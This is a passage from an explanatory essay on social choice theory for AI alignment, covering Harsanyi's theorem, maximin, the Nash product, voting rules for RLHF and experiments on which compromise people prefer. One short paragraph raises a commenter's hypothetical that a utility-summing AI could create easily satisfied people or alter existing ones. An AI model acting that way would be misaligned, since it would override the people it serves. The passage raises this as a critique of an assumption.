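The result changes if the patients dislike risk. With the risk-averse patient's utilities from earlier, the draw is worth 0.67 to each patient and plan B is worth 0.7, so every patient prefers plan B, and it also has the higher total. Defenders of addition can therefore account for much of the appeal of equality. If people would accept a smaller expected benefit to avoid a gamble that might leave them with nothing, adding up their utilities already favours even distributions, and the planner does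 not need to add a separate preference for equality.

### Being anyone with equal probability

Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights. His other argument, which he first sketched in 1953, aims at equal ones. It concerns an observer who has to rank social arrangements without knowing which member of society she will be. She has an equal chance of taking each person's place, together with that person's tastes. If she satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and judges each position by the preferences of the person who occupies it, she values a lottery *L* at

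$$W(L) = \frac{1}{n}\big(U_1(L) + U_2(L) + \dots + U_n(L)\big).$$

For a fixed population, the option with the highest average utility also has the highest total. In the clinic, this observer would see plan A as a one-third chance of saving one minute and a two-thirds chance of saving 101, the same gamble each patient faced in the draw.

The equal probabilities are meant to make her impartial. She cannot favour redistribution because she is poor if she does not know whether she is poor. The philosopher John Rawls also had people choose without knowing their position, but he thought they would refuse to rely on probabilities and would protect the worst-off.

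Even those who accept the probabilities face other difficulties. Mongin and Pivato ask how far anyone can take on the tastes of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, and who is judging once the observer has set her own preferences aside. They conclude that no solution to this problem has prevailed. Two rational observers may also have different attitudes to the risk of becoming one person rather than another, so it matters which observer is consulted.

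Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a shorter argument for equal weights. They add a requirement of impartiality to the aggregation theorem: the planner must be indifferent when people trade places in how well off they are and nothing else changes. A planner who gave Ann more weight than Bob would violate this requirement by caring which of them was better off. The argument doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else, but it does assume that Ann and Bob can have the same level of well-being, which the original three premises don't.

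### An argument for a friendly AI

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (Mennen, 2013) addressed people designing, on paper, a "friendly AI" that would act for all of humanity. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that such a system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Many of Mennen's readers disliked adding up utilities. He argued that they should learn to like it, because any alternative could lead the AI to make a choice that was bad for everyone in the population.

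Mennen argues that an AI with preferences of its own can end up choosing an option that everyone else likes less, even if those preferences only concern matters about which nobody else cares. Suppose that everyone is indifferent between A and B but the AI prefers B, and that everyone, including the AI, prefers C to D. The AI must choose between two lotteries. The first gives A with a probability of 99.9% and C otherwise, and the second gives B with a probability of 99.9% and D otherwise. Every person prefers the first. The AI will choose the second if it prefers B strongly enough, and if 99.9% is not high enough, the continuity axiom implies that some higher probability is. Mennen concludes that a designer who adds a term for equality to the AI's utility function, beyond what people's own risk aversion implies, risks building a system that everyone will sometimes disagree with.

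The designer could add a special rule making the AI choose any option that is best for everybody. Mennen thought such a rule would improve an AI that lacked it, but would also make the AI stop satisfying the axioms of expected utility.

A commenter replied that Mennen was overselling his case, because someone who dislikes the conclusion of a valid proof can reject a premise, and "it's math" does not settle which premises they should believe. The commenter also noticed that Mennen had assumed, without saying so, that the population and its preferences stay fixed. Without that assumption, an AI could raise the total by creating people who are easy to satisfy or by altering existing people. Mennen edited the post to state the assumption.

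Stuart Russell makes a different argument for summation, which is that it can accommodate people with different values. In remarks that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that nobody he knows in alignment research wants to install a single set of values in machines. He is answering the common objection that an AI cannot represent the values of all humanity because there is no single set to represent. He wants machines to learn a separate model of each person's preferences about how their life should go, billions of them if necessary, and he notes that Facebook already maintains more than two billion individual profiles. An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would then follow communitarian values in decisions that affected only communitarians, and individualist values in decisions that affected only individualists.

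The algebra supports his claim. If most people's utilities are the same whichever option is chosen, their terms cancel when the options are compared, so only the preferences of those affected make a difference. Adding up utilities therefore has an advantage over pooling anonymous labels into one reward model, where the majority's taste can decide what a minority sees even when the majority has nothing at stake.

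However, a person's term drops out of the sum only if that person has no preference about the matter. If Americans care how people in China live, and the system counts those preferences, then Americans are affected too. Russell's argument is therefore stronger if the AI adds up welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own life, than if it adds up all-things-considered preferences.

Russell also observes that if someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, we would say that your right to life trumps the belief "every time", which limits the weight that the belief can have. This is hard to reconcile with summation, because enough believers could still outweigh you even if each one's preference has limited weight. A right that wins every time has to come from something other than adding up preferences. Russell is more tentative in *If We Succeed* (2022). He treats how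 a machine should act when it affects several people as an open research problem, and lists the preferences of evil individuals among the difficulties.

### When people disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities, like roulette. Most decisions an AI system might make for a large population are more like betting on horses, since people disagree about what will happen.

Suppose Ann is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow and Bob is 90% sure it won't. A planner can give each of them a utility of 6, or offer a bet that gives Ann 10 and Bob 0 if it rains, and the reverse if it doesn't. Each expects 9 from the bet, so both prefer it to the guaranteed 6. But the bet produces a total utility of 10 whether or not it rains, while the guaranteed option produces 12. A planner who adds their utilities with equal weights will therefore refuse the bet they both want, whatever the planner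 believes about rain.

Unequal weights do not solve the general problem. Mongin and Pivato describe a theorem Mongin published in 1995 for people who form their own probabilities. If Ann and Bob have different utility functions but agree about at least one pair of prospects, and the planner obeys both expected utility and unanimity, then Ann and Bob must have identical beliefs. This is because the planner's expected utility multiplies one probability by one utility for each state of the world, while a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities contains two probabilities and two utilities for each state. The two expressions can match for every prospect only if the probabilities are the same, the utilities are the same, or one person has no weight.

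Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell examined what this means for an AI system with several principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). They asked which policies are Pareto optimal, in the sense that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each principal judges by their own beliefs. Such a policy still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights change as the system makes observations:

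$$\text{new weight}_i \;\propto\; \text{old weight}_i \times P_i(\text{what the system observed}).$$

If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, Ann's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Both would agree to this in advance, because each expects to be right. In effect, the system lets its principals bet their future influence on their beliefs. Because the weight applies to a person's whole utility function, someone who was badly wrong about medicine would also lose influence over decisions about housing.

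Mennen prefers to keep fixed weights. He suggests that a very capable AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone, so unanimity should apply to what people would want if they knew what the AI knows. Greaves reports a related argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people are sovereign in matters of taste but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. On this view the planner is right to refuse the rain bet, since Ann and Bob want it only because they disagree about the weather. That seems reasonable, but it weakens Mennen's objection to every other rule, because an AI that adds up utilities using its own probabilities can also make a choice that every living person opposes.

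### A fair chance for Bob

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond published an objection to the second premise, that the planner should obey expected utility. Suppose there is one kidney, and Ann and Bob need it equally. The planner can give it to Ann or toss a fair coin. If the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the total is 1 either way, so a planner who adds up utilities is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a chance.

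Ann would prefer to have the kidney for certain, so unanimity does not settle whether an even chance for each is better. Diamond's view conflicts with independence. The planner regards "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" as equally good, so independence implies that replacing certainty for Ann with an even chance for each makes no difference, but Diamond says it makes the prospect better.

A utilitarian can toss the coin to break a tie. But suppose arranging the toss delays the operation and lowers its chance of success from 100% to 99%. The total falls from 1 to 0.99, so the utilitarian gives the kidney straight to Ann, but many people would think a fair toss well worth one percentage point.

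Another reply is to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "Ann gets the kidney because the planner chose her" count as different outcomes. A planner who ranks the first above the second can prefer the draw without breaking any axiom. The added detail also explains why the planner should not toss again once the coin favours Ann, a question that is awkward for Diamond. The outcome now includes the fact that Bob has already had his chance.

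The reply works as long as the patients mind being treated unfairly, because the difference then appears in their utilities and the planner can add it up. If neither patient minds, both are indifferent between the two descriptions, and unanimity requires the planner to be indifferent too. A planner who values fairness even when the people affected don't care about it therefore cannot accept all three premises.

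The comments on Mennen's post include a version of Diamond's problem for AI systems. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90% turned into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. An AI that leaves neither worse off than fighting would has to prefer an even lottery between paperclips and staples to either result for certain, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. One participant proposed that the agents toss a coin first and then build an AI that maximises whichever the coin selected. Another objected that the agents would then be finding the fair compromise themselves, and the AI would not embody their joint preferences.

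Egalitarians can also reject the third premise. They would disagree with the first step of the fruit proof, which compared two coin flips. The first flip gave both people good fruit or gave both of them coconuts. The second always gave one person good fruit and the other a coconut. Each person had the same chances under both flips, so the planner had to be indifferent between them. An egalitarian prefers the first flip because it leaves both people equally well off. According to Bradley, one of the main criticisms of results like Harsanyi's is that respecting unanimity about prospects makes the planner insensitive to inequality in outcomes.

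Neither Ann nor Bob would give up anything to have the first flip rather than the second, so a defender of the premise can ask for whose sake the planner prefers the first. An egalitarian might answer that equality is valuable even if it isn't better for anyone in particular. The theorem is useful here because it traces their disagreement to a question about what matters.

### Whether these utilities measure well-being

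Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's proof but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi's planner adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent people's preferences over gambles. Sen complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" to connect these utilities to well-being.

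Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show what difference this could make. Suppose well-being is measurable, and a person with well-being *w* has a utility of √*w*. Compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of well-being each with one in which they have 10 and 0. Total well-being is the same, but total utility is 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's planner favours the equal outcome. That planner is a prioritarian, who gives extra importance to benefits for people who are worse off. The theorem supports utilitarianism about well-being only if utility rises in a straight line with well-being, which means it is rational to be risk-neutral about one's own well-being. But many people would rather have a moderately good life for certain than toss a coin between a life twice as good and a life worth nothing.

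Harsanyi never seemed to see the problem. He accused Sen of a "cumbersome camouflage operation" to avoid admitting that anyone who accepts the premises is a utilitarian. Greaves thinks he was right, for a reason he did not give. She uses the example of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. Talk of well-being before the 1940s was probably like this, she argues. People could say which life was better for someone without having settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was making an imprecise word precise, as a physicist does by deciding that "mass" will mean rest mass, rather than confusing utility with well-being.

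Greaves's argument works only if there is no better measure. Critics could propose counting just-noticeable differences in pleasure, or measuring the activity of whichever neurons turn out to produce happiness. Greaves replies that such scales may not reflect how much a change matters. There might be many more noticeable steps between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even though we would judge the two improvements equally important. She presents her conclusion as tentative, and it would not persuade someone confident that pleasure has natural units.

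Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without relying on the meaning of words. They suppose that a traditional utilitarian ranks risk-free outcomes by adding up well-being, measured however she likes, and then extends her ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Given some technical conditions, including enough variety in people's preferences, they prove that her measure of well-being must already have been a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

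For example, a coin flip gives one of two people 10 units of well-being and the other 0, while the alternative gives each of them 4.9 units for certain. If utility is again the square root of well-being, the flip has an expected utility of about 1.6 for each person and the sure thing has a utility of about 2.2, so both prefer the sure thing. A utilitarian who adds up well-being chooses the flip, because 10 is more than 9.8. She is then open to the same objection as maximin, that she has overruled everyone. To respect unanimity, she has to let people's attitudes to risk determine how much each gain counts.

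The Sen–Weymark objection is therefore more serious for a developer who claims that the total measures how well people's lives are going than for one who claims only to aggregate preferences.

### People who violate the axioms

The first premise is false as a description of people. Maurice Allais gave the best-known counterexample in 1953. Offered a choice between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of one million or a 10% chance of five million, many of the same people choose the five million. No utility function allows both choices. The first implies

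$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(\$0),$$

and the second implies the opposite.

Harsanyi knew that real choices can violate the axioms, and suggested using the preferences people would have under ideal conditions. Other responses assume less about people's preferences. Mongin and Pivato point out that the impartial-observer argument still works for outcomes without risk when the observer is the only one who satisfies the expected utility axioms. But the numbers she adds up then reflect her own attitude to risk. They also describe work by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon on people who cannot rank every pair of lotteries. Each person has a set of utility functions instead of one, and each function in the planner's set is a sum of individual ones.

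The most ambitious response, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023), derives a generalised utilitarian sum without assuming expected utility for either individuals or society. It relies on weaker dominance conditions, one over risky states of the world and one over individuals. The result also covers populations of varying size, which Mennen had to exclude. People's choices in Allais's problem therefore rule out the simplest version of the case for adding without refuting the case as a whole.

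Finding the utilities would be harder still. Russell defines the objectives that machines should pursue as people's "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". Nobody has ranked complete futures, let alone lotteries over them, and a system would have to infer the ranking from behaviour. Russell illustrates the difficulty with a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose.

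### How much the weights leave open

Even if all three premises hold, the theorem only establishes that the planner uses some set of positive weights. Greaves concedes this to Harsanyi's critics, and Fleurbaey and Mongin also stop at a weighted sum. The concession is larger than it may appear. Take the clinic's three plans again, with minutes as utilities:

| Weights for groups 1, 2 and 3 | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
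|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 67.7 | 51 | 65 | A |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3 | 51 | 45.6 | B |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 61 | 51 | 66 | C |

Each plan is best for some positive weights, so a scheduler could choose any of them and satisfy every premise of the theorem. Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that different observers could use different weights. Somebody therefore has to set the weights for an AI system, and the theorem doesn't determine what they should be.

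Harsanyi later proposed choosing each person's utility scale so that the weights are equal. This is always possible, so it achieves nothing. If the planner gives Ann's utilities twice the weight of Bob's, doubling all of Ann's numbers makes the weights equal without changing any decision. Mongin and Pivato show that the impartial observer's formula has the same weakness, because rescaling the utilities can make its equal weights unequal.

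Equal weights have no definite meaning without a rule for setting each person's utility scale. Karni and Weymark set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, and prove that unanimity and an axiom of impartiality together imply equal weights on those scales. An AI system could apply that rule, but it would treat the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone, even if one patient hardly cares when her appointment is and another will lose his job if he is late for work again.

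## The case for combining preferences by a different rule

A decision-maker can take everyone's preferences as given and combine them by a rule other than addition. She could multiply people's utilities, judge each option by how well off it leaves the worst-off person, or hold a vote. Supporters of these rules think that adding utilities would be inadequate whatever weights and scales were chosen.

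### Gains for some, losses for others

The best-known objection to adding up utilities, called the separateness of persons, comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Someone who has a painful operation to be healthy next year makes a sensible trade, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the health. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. But when the clinic adopts plan A, group 1 gives up nearly all the time it could have saved, and other people get the benefit.

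Rawls himself proposed applying maximin to a society's institutions, judging them by how they treat the least advantaged. He thought people would choose this rule if they didn't know their own position in society.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin is an absurd way to make decisions. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that you would have to fly to. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, so it requires you to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the Chicago job. It would also forbid you from ever crossing a street, because you might be hit by a car.

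Rawls objected to assigning probabilities without evidence, but Harsanyi thought nobody could avoid it. If you choose between a bet that pays $100 when a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 when she loses, your choice shows which result you think is at least as likely as the other. Someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if she were nearly certain to end up worst off, and Harsanyi saw no justification for such pessimism.

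His moral examples are more troubling for Rawls. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Maximin requires giving the drug to the second patient because he is worse off. It would also require funding a very expensive treatment that slightly helped one severely disabled person, even if many others had to give up higher education to pay for it.

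According to Harsanyi, Rawls knew about such implications and accepted them, because he thought that sacrificing one person's interests for a greater total treats that person as a mere means. Harsanyi answered that denying someone a drug he has no prior claim to does not treat him as a means. He added that if it did, letting the otherwise healthy patient die so that the other could live a few more months would wrong the healthy patient in the same way, and more seriously.

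Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so he could consistently reject it in a hospital ward. Anyone who wants an AI system to use maximin for scheduling or triage cannot make that defence. But the antibiotic case does not show that adding up utilities is right either, since a person can give the drug to the healthy patient and still object to plan A.

Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals rather than decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for the total. If so, Harsanyi's example of the Chicago job is weaker evidence than he thought, because the person who boards the plane risks only her own life.

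### Between the sum and the worst-off

The Nash product is a compromise between addition and maximin. John Nash introduced it as a solution to bargaining problems, in which each party can walk away and accept some fallback. If $d_i$ is person *i*'s utility from the fallback, the rule is to choose the option with the largest

$$N(x) = \big(U_1(x)-d_1\big)\times\big(U_2(x)-d_2\big)\times\dots\times\big(U_n(x)-d_n\big).$$

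If groups differ in size, each group's gain is raised to a power that reflects its size. In the clinic, the groups are the same size, and we can treat saving no time as the fallback. Each of the three rules then leads to a different plan.

| Rule | Plan A (1, 101, 101) | Plan B (51, 51, 51) | Plan C (45, 90, 60) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 203 | 153 | 195 | A |
| Nash product | 10,201 | 132,651 | 243,000 | C |
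| Maximin | 1 | 51 | 45 | B |

The product depends on proportional changes. Raising group 1 from one minute to two would double plan A's score, while raising group 2 from 101 minutes to 102 would add only 1%. An option that leaves anyone with no gain scores zero.

Moore and colleagues describe a family of rules, taken from the economist Hervé Moulin, that connects all three. For positive utilities and equal groups, it can be written as

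$$W_\alpha(x) = \begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_i \frac{U_i(x)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \ne 1\\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_i \log U_i(x) & \alpha = 1.\end{cases}$$

The number α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary sum. At α = 1 it ranks options as the Nash product does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows, the lowest utility matters more, until the ranking matches maximin. With the clinic's numbers, plan A is best only when α is below about 0.11, so a slight aversion to inequality is enough to reject it. Plan C is best from there up to about 9, and plan B is best only beyond that, where the aversion is extreme.

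Unlike the sum, the Nash product also does not require the scheduler to decide how a unit of utility for one group compares with a unit for another. Doubling all of group 1's utilities doubles every plan's product, so the best plan stays the same.

It does have to decide what each group's fallback is. Suppose that group 1 could already save 40 minutes a visit by going to another clinic. Plan A would save it less than that, so group 1 would use the other clinic instead. Plan C would give it a gain of 5 minutes and plan B a gain of 11, so the products become 5 × 90 × 60 = 27,000 for C and 11 × 51 × 51 = 28,611 for B. The scheduler now chooses plan B, which is better for group 1, because group 1 has an alternative. Bargaining tends to work this way, but this is an odd principle of fairness, since people with poor alternatives get less.

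The product also doesn't fully answer the objection about the separateness of persons. Moving from plan B to plan C takes six minutes from group 1 and gives the other groups 39 and 9, so the product still lets gains for some outweigh a loss for others. It only requires larger gains when the person losing has little. A person who objects to all such trades has more reason to favour maximin, but then has to answer the case of the patient with pneumonia. Harsanyi's unanimity argument for the sum counts against both rules, because a planner who applies either one to final utilities will sometimes reject a gamble that everyone wants.

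### What a developer would need to know

To use the product of utilities or maximin, an AI developer would need better data than annotators usually provide. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives every annotator a utility of 2 with one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but the first reply has the higher product, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

With one comparison from each annotator, the developer may be unable to tell indifference from strong disagreement. Each reply wins about half the time both when people hardly care which one they get and when two equal camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell such populations apart. The developer can then compare each person's answers with one another, and people with strong preferences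 answer more consistently than indifferent people do. The time annotators take to answer may also indicate how much they care.

Developers usually collect anonymous, one-off comparisons, which makes it hard to use any rule that protects people with strong objections. They could fix this fairly easily by recording which answers came from the same person.

### Rankings alone

If a developer has only rankings, she needs a voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no such rule can have every property one might want. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain, he asked for a method of turning individual rankings into a collective one that meets four conditions:

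- It works whatever rankings people have.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.

With three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies all four. One person's preferences then decide the collective ranking, whatever anyone else wants.

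Familiar methods fail in different places. A separate majority vote on each pair satisfies the last two conditions but can produce the kind of loop that no reward model can fit, and the Borda count fails the last condition. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that designers who want to avoid dictators and people with vetoes have to give up the last condition. Many rules remain, and they can disagree completely. Suppose 23 people rank three replies, P, Q and R:

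| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

R wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for Q and 20 for P. Instant runoff first eliminates R, the reply with the fewest first places, and P then beats Q by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here: P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8. Dropping the narrowest result, P's win over Q, makes Q the winner.

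Arrow's theorem does not apply to the utilitarian sum, which uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that AI systems might avoid the theorem for this reason, if they can compare one person's preferences with another's. But he points to other impossibility theorems, about decisions that affect who will exist, which cover sums, products and every other formula that ranks all outcomes. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that anyone who ranks all possible populations must accept at least one of six unpalatable conclusions. One is that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Another is that adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many fairly happy ones.

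Eckersley therefore recommends that AI systems making high-stakes decisions leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to different rankings. When a pair is unranked, a system could ask a human or do nothing. He admits that none of the available responses is ideal. These theorems matter little for a clinic choosing between fixed plans for existing patients, but they would matter more for a system that allocates a national health budget, which affects people's fertility and lifespans.

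### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining preferences openly instead of leaving it to a training formula. Stuart Russell, a co-author, defends adding up preferences elsewhere. In their simplest proposal, a jury ranks several replies to each prompt, and the developer combines the rankings by a stated voting rule before training the reward model. A second is to train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample. The developer could add these ratings, multiply them or take the lowest. A third is to let simulated people vote on candidate replies each time a user asks something.

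They also discuss which properties matter most for chatbots. One is that near-copies of an option should not affect the outcome, as they can in RLHF. Suppose 52% of a group prefers a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins a vote on first choices with 48%, against 26% for each floor.

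Averages are also vulnerable to exaggeration. If one annotator thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and two others think it deserves 6, honest ratings average 5. If the first annotator reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median, or middle rating, is 6 whether she exaggerates or not. A sum of ratings has the same weakness as an average, so a utilitarian who lets people state their own utilities needs some way to discourage exaggeration. Voting does not remove the problem, because under every reasonable voting rule some voters will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

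### Settling a cycle by lottery

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose a voting rule whose result is a set of probabilities. This suits chatbots, which choose their words partly at random anyway. Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer reply *y* to reply *z*, minus the share who prefer *z* to *y*. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities *p* such that, for every rival set *q*,

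$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0.$$

In other words, if we draw one reply from *p* and another from *q*, people will on average like the first at least as much as the second. When one reply beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. When three replies form a symmetrical cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, each gets a probability of one third.

Nash learning from human feedback came closest to the best achievable total in the worst-case analysis of RLHF. (It uses Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash product.) Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method leads to a maximal lottery. They also cite a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy Arrow's main requirements once lotteries are allowed. A more recent paper, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), characterises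 maximal lotteries by a different set of conditions, including consistency when two populations merge.

To test the idea, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population in which 40% ranked red first, green second and blue last, and 60% ranked blue first, red second and green last. The model trained with RLHF nearly always answered red, while the model trained to approximate a maximal lottery nearly always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue and the lottery model still answered blue. In a third experiment, the population's preferences formed a cycle. The lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, although there was no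 good reason to favour it.

The cycle experiment clearly favours lotteries, but the first experiment is more debatable. Two-fifths of its population rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. Suppose a first choice is worth 3 to everyone, a second choice 2 and a third choice 1. Then, for five representative people, the sum (12 for red against 11 for blue), the Nash product (72 against 27) and maximin (a lowest utility of 2 against 1) would all choose red. Anyone who rejects addition because it neglects the people who lose out should therefore be wary of lotteries, which follow majorities closely and ignore how much the minority minds.

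Maximal lotteries can also be unstable. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) includes an example in which a small change in the mix of two populations changes the lottery's probabilities, even though no majority preference reverses. It proposes choosing the lottery with the best guaranteed performance across all plausible mixes, which applies maximin to populations instead of people.

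### What people choose when the rules disagree

Philosophers usually test rules like these against their own intuitions, but Moore and colleagues tested them on three groups of 33 members of the public. They used the health-department scenarios on which plans A and B are based. Depending on the scenario, the proposals reduced the days patients waited for an appointment, the minutes they travelled or the cost of a visit, or increased the years they would live. Participants had to say which proposal was "the best compromise".

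In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the Nash product led to different choices in 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, or 0.8%. The researchers drew 18 of these at random, along with 16 in which the rules led to the same choice. With equal groups and only three values, the two rules can strictly conflict only when one proposal gives the groups 1, 101 and 101 and another gives each group 51. A second set of scenarios therefore used any whole number from 1 to 101, and the rules led to different choices 17% of the time.

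Some participants saw charts because so many numbers are hard to take in. One kind of chart showed each proposal as a set of bars whose total area was proportional to the sum. The other showed each proposal as a three-dimensional box whose volume was the Nash product. Participants saw one kind of chart, both or neither. Each condition had 102 people, who each answered four scenarios. All were adults in the United States working on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and had passed a test on reading the charts. Only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the test passed.

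| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose neither | Chose the shared proposal when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

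Guessing would produce 33% in each case. Participants favoured the product in every condition, including the one that charted only the sum, so the charts do not seem to have caused this preference. The second set of scenarios showed the same pattern. Participants without charts were much less consistent. When the rules agreed, they chose the proposal both rules recommended only 42% of the time. When the rules disagreed, more of them chose the proposal that neither rule recommended than the one with the largest total. The numbers probably confused some of them.

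Moore and colleagues also compared the product with an inequality-averse sum, which is the average benefit minus a penalty for the gaps between groups. They varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 1, and participants preferred the product's proposal whenever the two rules gave different ones. But at weights of 0.2 and 0.3 the rules gave the same proposal in every scenario tested, so a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality explains the choices as well as the product does. Where the product and maximin gave different proposals, participants again strongly favoured the product's.

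Older experiments compared maximising the total with maximin, which maximises the share of the worst-off person. Moore and colleagues report that Justin Bruner found participants preferred to maximise the total when choosing between distributions of resources, and that Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and colleagues obtained a similar result. These findings are compatible with the newer ones, because most people may reject maximin for sacrificing too much for the worst-off and reject plan A for sacrificing too little. The earlier participants may therefore have chosen the total over maximin without being committed to adding.

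The researchers gave the same problems to language models. GPT-4, released in 2023, chose the product's proposal in 60 to 67 of 72 responses per condition and never chose the sum's. But when the two rules agreed, it did better than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Much more capable models have since replaced all the ones tested, so these results are now of historical interest.

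### How often the choice of rule matters

Moore and colleagues searched three existing datasets for cases where the sum and the product disagree. They found 1,521 out of 98,694 cases (1.5%) in Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against an action; 3 out of 291 (1%) in NLPositionality, which records moral judgements from different demographic groups; and 89 out of 12,600 (0.7%) in the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save.

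In one case where the two rules give different answers, Owen wants to help his friend Jake, who is having trouble with his girlfriend, by sending her flowers in Jake's name. Values such as friendship support this, but the girlfriend's right not to be deceived counts against it. Owen should not send the flowers if the utilities are added, but should if they are multiplied. The product's answer does not seem fairer, and the "groups" here are values rather than people, so it is unclear why protecting the worst-off among them would matter.

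The researchers call these percentages ballpark figures because they depend heavily on the method used to turn the data into utilities. In the examples they print from Value Kaleidoscope and the Moral Machine, all utilities lie between 1 and 2. Over such a narrow range, multiplying and adding nearly always give the same ranking, so disagreements were bound to be rare. The two rules rank options differently when someone would get almost nothing, as in plan A.

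Some evidence also comes from training. Michiel Bakker and colleagues built a system that wrote statements people with different opinions could endorse. They tried combining people's predicted agreement by sum, product and maximin. According to Moore and colleagues, all three did better than ignoring individual preferences, with little difference between them. For tasks like this, finding out what each person thinks may matter more than the formula used to combine their views.

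### Whether the participants were rejecting addition

Participants saw minutes, days, dollars and years rather than utilities. The Nash product ranks plans in the same order as a sum of logarithms, so a participant who agrees with it could be a utilitarian who thinks that extra minutes matter less and less. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 minute to 51 is worth 3.9, and going from 51 to 101 is worth 0.7. If she added those values across groups, she would agree with the product every time.

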